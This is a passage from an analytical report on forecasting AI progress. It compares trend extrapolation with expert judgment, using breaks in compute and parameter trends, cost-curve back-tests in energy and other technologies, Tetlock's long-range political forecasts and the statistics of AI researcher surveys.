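The ranking of experts above superforecasters is uncertain. Their forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were almost identical, and superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. The 2025 survey doesn't support a simple ranking by optimism either, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

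Todd also made his comparison two months before many of the forecasts were due, when forecasts that were too low could already have been proved wrong but most of those that were too high could not. The figures for the end of 2025, which avoid this problem, are more mixed. Forecasts were too low on Cybench and revenue but too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

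People whose forecasts were too low had usually taken at least some account of the trend. Several started from outdated figures, as on Cybench, revenue and the time horizon. On FrontierMath, the public's forecast for 2025 was close to a straight line in percentage points. These are mistakes in applying a trend, and someone extending a line by formula could make them too. A more recent starting value would have helped, though more expertise might not have.

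Choosing the slower of two trends is a different kind of error. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends. If both trends are equally likely, that forecast minimises the expected squared error on a logarithmic scale, but it will be wrong whichever trend holds. Growth continued at the faster rate, so forecasts made this way were too low on many benchmarks, all for the same reason.

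By April 2026 there was less reason to forecast halfway between the two trend lines, because the faster growth had lasted for two years. The midpoint for the 80% time horizon would have been about 4.5 hours, and the median expert and median superforecaster both forecast at least an hour less.

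## AI trends that changed course, and who saw it coming

In METR's data, most of the error in forecasts a year or more ahead came from extending an old slope after growth had sped up. Human forecasters beat a trend line at long horizons only if they foresee such changes. Several of the series that AI forecasters extend have changed course before, and some people had published predictions about those changes in advance.

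### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI later added data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with no sign of the faster growth to come. Extending that older trend from 2012 would have predicted a sevenfold increase by the time of AlphaGo Zero, which is too low by a factor of about 40,000.

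OpenAI thought the fast trend could last several more years, but warned that cost and physics would eventually slow it. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, was bolder and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to last five more years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which had cost about $10 million, the cost of a run would reach $20 billion in roughly four years and $200 billion in five or six. The first figure was about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the second was 1% of US GDP. Even an extra thousandfold fall in hardware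 prices would extend the trend by only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

OpenAI's compute trend ended almost immediately. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reported that the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser (2022) then repeated the cost argument with newer prices in *AI and Compute*, a report for a Georgetown University think tank. They calculated that a model on OpenAI's trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if the price of compute halved every two years. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had.

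Both cost arguments correctly predicted that the trend would end, but nobody was close to the spending limits when it did. Lohn and Musser used deliberately low assumptions to put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at about $1.65 million, and considered an outside estimate of $4.6 million more accurate. Even the higher figure is less than AlphaGo Zero cost and thousands of times below Carey's limit for a private company. A spending limit gives the latest date by which a trend must break, but it can break years earlier for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so they could grow cheaply until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

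Once the trend broke, OpenAI's line forecast training compute badly even at short horizons. By Lohn and Musser's figures, the line was 5.5 times too high for GPT-3, while assuming no change from AlphaGo Zero would have been too low by only a factor of two. Extended to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the line gives about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, so the line was about 90 times too high. The no-change rule was about 120 times too low, a slightly larger error.

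A different trend line would have done much better. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI found that compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the ten largest at any time. Starting from GPT-3, the first rate gives a forecast for GPT-4's compute that is about 2.5 times too low, and the second gives one about 3.5 times too high. OpenAI had based its trend line on a few record-breaking models, and two versions of AlphaGo were enough to steepen the trend in such models. Both versions were unusual because they used most of their compute to simulate games. When Epoch AI excluded them, growth among the ten largest models still slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018, so the slowdown was real, but OpenAI's choice of models had exaggerated it.

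The slower trend has held up since. In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended assuming that training compute would grow four- to fivefold a year. Growth at those rates from Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 would reach 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ and lists it as the largest known training run.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026). The 90% range is four- to sixfold a year. The estimate could easily miss a recent change because it is an average over six years and Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs since early 2025.

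### Processor clock speeds

A chip's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel's desktop processors went from 60 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached about 130 gigahertz by 2014, but they were still running at around 4 gigahertz.

Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which let them raise the speed without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further, because too much current leaked through the transistors. Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, had warned in 2001 that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Because he knew roughly how much heat a chip could tolerate,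 he could see that the trend would have to end within a few years.

Similar warnings about transistor counts were premature. Moore's law has mostly held since the 1970s, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the computing researcher Neil Thompson, though researchers began warning of a slowdown early in this century. Transistor size also had physical limits, but they were further away than the limit on heat.

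When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. Lohn and Musser attribute this shift towards parallel computing to fears that Moore's law was ending, and say it partly explains the later boom in training compute. Someone in 2004 who correctly predicted flat clock speeds would still have been badly wrong about AI if they had concluded that it would soon run short of computing power.

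### Parameter counts after Chinchilla

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and for several years people used their number as a rough measure of how advanced a language model was. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) traces their growth from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later, and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 less than three years after that. If the slower growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had continued, the leading models would have had nearly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Instead, they were about a tenth the size of GPT-4 but more capable.

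One reason was that developers changed how they used compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train on more text only by using fewer parameters. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* lists this result among several reasons models shrank, along with methods that let models use more compute to answer each question.

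Lohn and Musser's report, written a few months before the Chinchilla results, shows how much the choice of series mattered. They took "GPT-4" to mean a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and used an OpenAI equation to estimate that training it would take 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Their parameter count was almost ten times that of the real GPT-4, but their compute estimate was only twice the real figure.

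Experts could see this break coming once the Chinchilla results were out. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the old race for higher processor clock speeds. Outsiders could read about the reason for the change before they could measure it, because OpenAI had stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4.

### The "wall" of late 2024

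By 2024, developers were using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, as for the later stages of training. That November, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

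OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that, with the new techniques, tripling the small budget for post-training helped at least as much as tripling the huge budget for pre-training. In its illustration, the techniques cut the pre-training needed to reach the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training unchanged at $2 million. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although compute had previously risen about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT.

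The commentators were therefore partly right about pre-training but wrong about progress. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If they had followed the trend in the largest training runs, which was fivefold growth a year, they would have reached about 56 times by the end of that period. Their abilities still improved faster than before. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

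Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the argument that the slowdown in pre-training was temporary, because companies had run out of chips and, while they waited for new data centers, had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI likewise predicted in September 2025 that the next full generation, GPT-6, would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

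A similar warning followed in early 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding reasoning training at its current rate for only one or two more years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* inferred that the exceptional growth in AI's abilities could soon slow. In November 2026 the index was still rising at the same rate and METR's latest doubling time had not lengthened, though the companies may have been right about the training method.

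### Which breaks people can foresee

| Change | How long the old trend had lasted | Main cause | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute speeds up, 2012 | 53 years | New method | No well-known forecast |
| Clock speeds level off, mid-2000s | About three decades | Physical limit | Gelsinger, a few years earlier |
| Growth in training compute slows, 2018 | About 5 years | Probably cost | Carey gave a latest date, years too late |
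| Parameter counts fall, after March 2023 | About 5 years | Proxy lost its link to ability | Chinchilla results, a year earlier |
| Ability outpaces training compute, 2024 | About 6 years | New method | Little outside the companies |

How long a trend had already lasted did not predict how much longer it would continue. The oldest trend in the table had the sharpest break.

Limits set by cost and physics were the easiest to foresee, and foreseeing them took arithmetic more than inside knowledge. Brockman knew far more about OpenAI's plans than Carey did, but Carey's forecast was better. Once an experiment had shown why a proxy was misleading, people could predict its failure about a year in advance.

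New methods are much harder to predict because a forecaster who could describe one in detail would be close to inventing it. Erdil gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who assumed in an influential 2013 paper on automation that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. He also reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil concludes that forecasters should expect many sudden gains over a decade. That justifies a wider range and perhaps a higher median, but forecasters still can't tell from it which trend will change or when.

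The early warnings about Moore's law and the "wall" were false alarms, and so was Lohn and Musser's prediction that AI research would turn away from sheer computing power towards specialised applications. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, mostly for general-purpose models. They were right, though, that it couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months.

The table and the false alarms together contain about as many wrong predictions of a slowdown as right ones. In the crossover model, a false alarm adds as much error as correctly predicting a real break of the same size removes, so at that ratio judges would be little or no more accurate than the trend line. But these are famous cases, and people remember dramatic failures better than quiet successes, so the true ratio could be quite different.

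The successful warnings and the false alarms were all about slowdowns, while both breaks that people missed were accelerations. In each false alarm, forecasters identified a real limit on one input, such as pre-training, and assumed that developers would not find a substitute. A forecast that a particular input will stop growing therefore deserves more trust than a forecast that AI will stop improving.

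### Limits on compute today

Money is a limit on further growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to use savings or raise outside money.

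This spending has been easy to predict a few months ahead. In February, Epoch AI forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the actual figure as $156.1 billion. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter would have been about 10% too low.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the compute used in training. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between generations of chips.

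The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world supply has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

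This is the same kind of argument as Carey's, but its date is much less certain. If a series grows g times a year relative to its limit, misjudging the limit by a factor of k moves the date by ln k/ln g years. Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025 a model on OpenAI's old trend line would need every data-center chip in the world for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that by only one year, because the line rose steeply. With g at 1.33, misjudging the two companies' share by a factor of two moves the date by 2.4 years.

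Power and construction also limit growth, but forecasters can see some of the new capacity coming. A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so most of those that will open in 2027 and 2028 are already under way or announced. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expected to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. If it has 12 by the end of that year, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, slightly slower than before.

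Growth in computing capacity at the largest single site may also be about to slow. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months. Companies can get around this limit by training one model across several sites.

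AI companies have less room to make training runs longer. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. It estimates that leading models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about threefold, unless companies added chips faster.

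Epoch AI's publications give different forecasts. *Trends in AI* describes the present growth as likely to continue through 2030, while the May 2026 analysis of the companies' shares predicts a slowdown within a few years unless the economy changes fundamentally. Over four years, fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 625 and threefold annual growth by 81, so the two forecasts would differ by a factor of almost eight. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and companies could keep finding better ways to use them.

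## Long-run forecasting records in other technologies and in politics

Data on AI's abilities don't go back far enough to test ten-year forecasts. But cost records for solar panels, chips and chemicals go back decades, and researchers have used them to score forecasts from both experts and simple curves. In politics, a small set of 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 can now be checked.

### Experts and cost curves in energy

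In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of possible costs. The researchers used four statistical models to produce forecasts from various past years, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

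Each model was based on one of two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, two doublings cut it by 36%. Using Wright's law to forecast the cost in a particular year also requires a forecast of cumulative production.

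*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The longest forecasts were for ten years ahead.

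Six technologies are a small sample. If the models and the experts were equally good and the technologies were unrelated, the models would still come closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Energy technologies are related, which makes the result even less conclusive, and the researchers warn against assuming that models are better in general. The experts' ranges are a clearer weakness, because a well-calibrated range of this kind should contain the true value 90% of the time. In forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

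Both methods underestimated progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Experts could have followed those policies as they developed, while the models contained no information about them. Yet the experts mostly failed to foresee the break in trend, and their forecasts were usually further off than the models'.

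Experts also underestimated how quickly the costs of wind power and batteries would fall. Wind experts surveyed in 2015 expected large cost reductions, but costs fell even faster. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a second survey, in 2020, in which experts expected future costs to be about 50% lower than predicted in 2015. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

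The same paper recommends Wright's law instead, but its forecast shows how much judgment a long extrapolation can need. It reports that battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of production, that production has grown by 60% a year, and that the two trends together point to a price of $27 in 2050. But 26 years of 60% growth would bring almost 18 doublings, which would cut a $100 price to about 30 cents, while a price of $27 requires only four. The forecast must therefore assume that production growth slows sharply, which raises the predicted price almost 90-fold.

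Experts are sometimes too optimistic about technology. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In the 2022 tournament, experts also expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. So a forecaster can't correct expert opinion just by assuming faster progress.

Experts may do better when they judge a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised. Researchers then match those ratings to the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method's cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The costs of these technologies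 were already known, though, and wide ranges overlap more easily with actual costs.

### Back-tests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, so they dropped it from the final comparison.

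Moore's law and Wright's law gave similar forecasts because cumulative production usually grew exponentially. When it doubles at regular intervals, a fixed cost reduction per doubling is also a fixed reduction per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law seemed slightly better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far.

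Nagy and colleagues measured errors in logarithms and found that the square root of the typical error grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, so knowing how erratic a technology's costs are is more useful than choosing the best rule.

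Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, using very similar data. They fitted it to the five most recent yearly changes in cost and repeated this wherever the data allowed, which gave 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies. Of these, 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. Once they allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as their random-walk formula predicts. They left trend breaks in the data and concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

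They also found that costs that fell faster were more erratic. The table applies their random-walk formula to their estimates for four technologies, without the corrections for persistent shocks or for uncertainty in the estimated size of the shocks. It gives the typical error of a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, first as a ratio and then as years of progress at the technology's usual rate.

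| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical ten-year error | Equivalent in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | factor of 2.3 | 8 |
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Hard drives | 44% | factor of 5.8 | 3.0 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | factor of 94 | 5.4 |

Of the technologies compared, solar panels have the smallest error in forecast cost but the largest error in when a given cost will be reached. The trend is therefore useful for estimating the price of a solar panel in ten years, but of little use for estimating when the price will reach a particular level.

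These samples probably make trend lines look more reliable than they are. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten uninterrupted years of data on both cost and production, which excludes inventions that never sold. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They report that their main results hardly changed when they included or left out different technologies, but that check can't correct for technologies that were never in the database.

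### Reviews of old technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues checked whether past forecasts came true and tested whether nine characteristics of the forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, which did worse than random guessing. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

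That pattern suggests asking experts whether something will happen and using a trend to estimate the date. But these forecasters chose their own questions. A forecaster with a good data series would extend it, while one who wanted to predict a new kind of machine would have to ask experts. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the questions rather than the methods. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by applying both methods to the same technologies.

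In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that they offer few useful lessons. He drew heavily on a collection Carie Mullins compiled in 2018. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and others could be scored only with information that is hard to find. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and often had little incentive to be accurate. Most of the old studies also provide no way to compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, so nobody can tell whether a 50% success rate is good or bad. The lack of a baseline especially weakens Fye and colleagues' finding about long-term forecasts, because the long-term questions in their sample may simply have been harder.

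The scientific literature on trend extrapolation is also small. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for work published since 1990 and found 5,498 results, only 25 of which were relevant studies of the method applied to technologies. They report that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best, because the choice depends on the data, the available experts and the purpose of the forecast.

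### Political experts over 25 years

The best-known long study of expert judgment is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covered forecasts one, three and five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields on questions in their own specialty. When forecasting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, they also struggled to beat a rule that projected past frequencies forward. Reviewers often exaggerated these results. Tetlock points out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) that the project never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, or that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

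The later paper scores some longer forecasts from the same project. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions in 40 cases. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

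The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) over the three forecast horizons. The last column gives the score for always forecasting the average frequency of change, which only someone who already knew the outcomes could have done.

| Subject | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

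Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Errors on both subjects grew as forecasts looked further ahead, but they grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Nuclear experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did, although one might have expected them to exaggerate the danger they study.

The nuclear experts beat the no-change rule by a wide margin only at 10 and 25 years. Of the 42 nuclear questions, one had a positive outcome within five years, four within ten and five within 25. The no-change rule gives every change a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of positive outcomes, which was 0.024 at five years, 0.095 at ten and 0.119 at 25. The rule was very hard to beat at five years because almost nothing had changed. Later, people who could identify the countries most likely to change had an advantage.

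Here, judgment gained an advantage over the simple no-change rule as the forecast horizon lengthened, because that rule ignores changes that build up over time. A trend line for AI already projects continued change, so its forecasts don't get worse for that reason.

The nuclear result also rests on very little data. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under hypothetical outcomes and found that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

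It is also easy to get long-range probabilities wrong through faulty arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 10% chance in five years then becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate, so someone with a good five-year forecast can still give a poor one for 25 years.

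### Applying these records to AI

The energy comparison is the closest match to forecasting AI, because expert forecasts and curves covered the same measured quantities and both could use past data. Its result was also similar to that of the recent AI surveys, in which experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In both fields growth was faster than the past trend suggested, so the evidence comes mainly from periods when cautious forecasts were bound to do badly. It is less useful for judging how the methods compare when progress slows.

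Forecasting solar costs ten years ahead may be easier than forecasting AI ten years ahead, because solar costs change more slowly. At 10% a year, the cost of solar panels falls by a factor of about 2.7 in a decade. METR's task time horizon grows by that factor in ten months if it doubles every seven months. Transistors are a better comparison because their cost falls faster. At the usual rate, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 in twenty years. METR's time horizon would grow by that factor in 8.4 years if it doubled every seven months, or in 5.2 years if it doubled every 131 days.

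It isn't clear whether forecast errors depend more on calendar time or on the amount of progress. Elections, wars and recessions don't come more often because a technology improves quickly. But a fast-growing series reaches limits on money, electricity and materials sooner, and the slower technologies in past forecasting records may never have reached those limits.

Farmer and Lafond fitted the relationship between how fast a technology improves and how volatile its progress is in two ways, and these fits give a rough idea of the errors to expect when forecasting AI. If METR's measure, doubling every seven months, behaved like the technologies in their data, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 23 under one fit and about 160 under the other, equivalent to 2.6 and 4.3 years of progress. But METR's measure grows faster than any cost in their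 sample fell, so applying either fit to AI is an extrapolation.

Short AI data series are less of a problem than they might seem. Farmer and Lafond often had only 15 or 20 yearly values per series, and used just five yearly changes for each forecast. METR already has about seven years of data. But AI forecasters lack a large set of separate histories from which to learn how large forecast errors usually are. AI benchmarks can't provide one, because the same models and training methods raise scores on many of them at once.

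Early in a technology's life, the form of the curve is also uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* found that reasonable models gave substantially different cost forecasts for the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even when they used the same learning rate. The forecasts differed because the models made different assumptions about which designs, regions and parts of a project share learning. AI forecasters have a similar choice between models based on time, compute or a combination of inputs.

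Measuring AI's progress is harder than measuring the cost of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change. Farmer and Lafond also had some trouble with products that changed, such as televisions, which improved as they became cheaper. They think better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. METR has had to replace or add tasks in less than two years, so some of the error in a long AI forecast will come from changes in the measure.

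Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tied, and curves that forecast AI ability from dates and from compute will likewise give similar results while training compute grows about fivefold a year. If compute growth slowed to threefold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten months on the curve based on compute but stay at seven on the curve based on dates. The cost data can't show which would be right, because production in those industries rarely stopped growing exponentially.

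## Researcher surveys about dates decades away

Many of the published dates for human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers, because nobody has decades of measurements to extrapolate from. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each round had between 352 and 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts released the 2024 results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

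In 2023 the organisers invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% took part. The invitation didn't mention risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### From answers to a median date

The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses the machines, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science.

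In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimate how many years it will be until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The organisers then fit a curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, under which the chance of arrival within t years is

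F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

Here k controls the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) makes the total probability 1. The organisers choose k and θ to minimise the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who put the chance within 150 years at 90%, when the value on their fitted curve was 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points made little difference to the pooled result.

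Finally, the organisers average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Averaging the years instead wouldn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. On a related question about automating all occupations, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000.

Taking the median probability for each year instead can give a very different answer. If three researchers put the chance by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. In the 2023 data, the median gave less weight than the mean to both very early and very late dates.

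### Several dates from one survey

The wording of the question changed the answer by 17 years. The pooled answers reached 50% after 17 years when the survey gave probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years when it gave years and asked for probabilities. The organisers assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. Grace and colleagues give the two versions equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

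Some respondents estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap between the two dates, which is almost three times as long as the 24-year wait for the earlier one. People who got the occupations question had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers first, which may have brought difficulties to mind. The survey didn't tell them to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and some may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines.

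| What the 2023 respondents were forecasting | How the answers were combined | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, with fixed probabilities | Mean | 2040 |
| Every task, with fixed years | Mean | 2057 |
| Every task, both wordings | Mean | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both wordings | Mean | 2116 |
| Tasks and occupations together | Median | 2073 |

Adamczewski prefers the summary in the last row, though he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He found that the press and other writers had reported the tasks date far more often than the occupations date, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date.

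A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski found that researchers' estimates of the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a pooled figure close to 50% would describe few of them. Researchers seem to underestimate this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much their views on high-level machine intelligence differed from a typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

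### Why the dates moved

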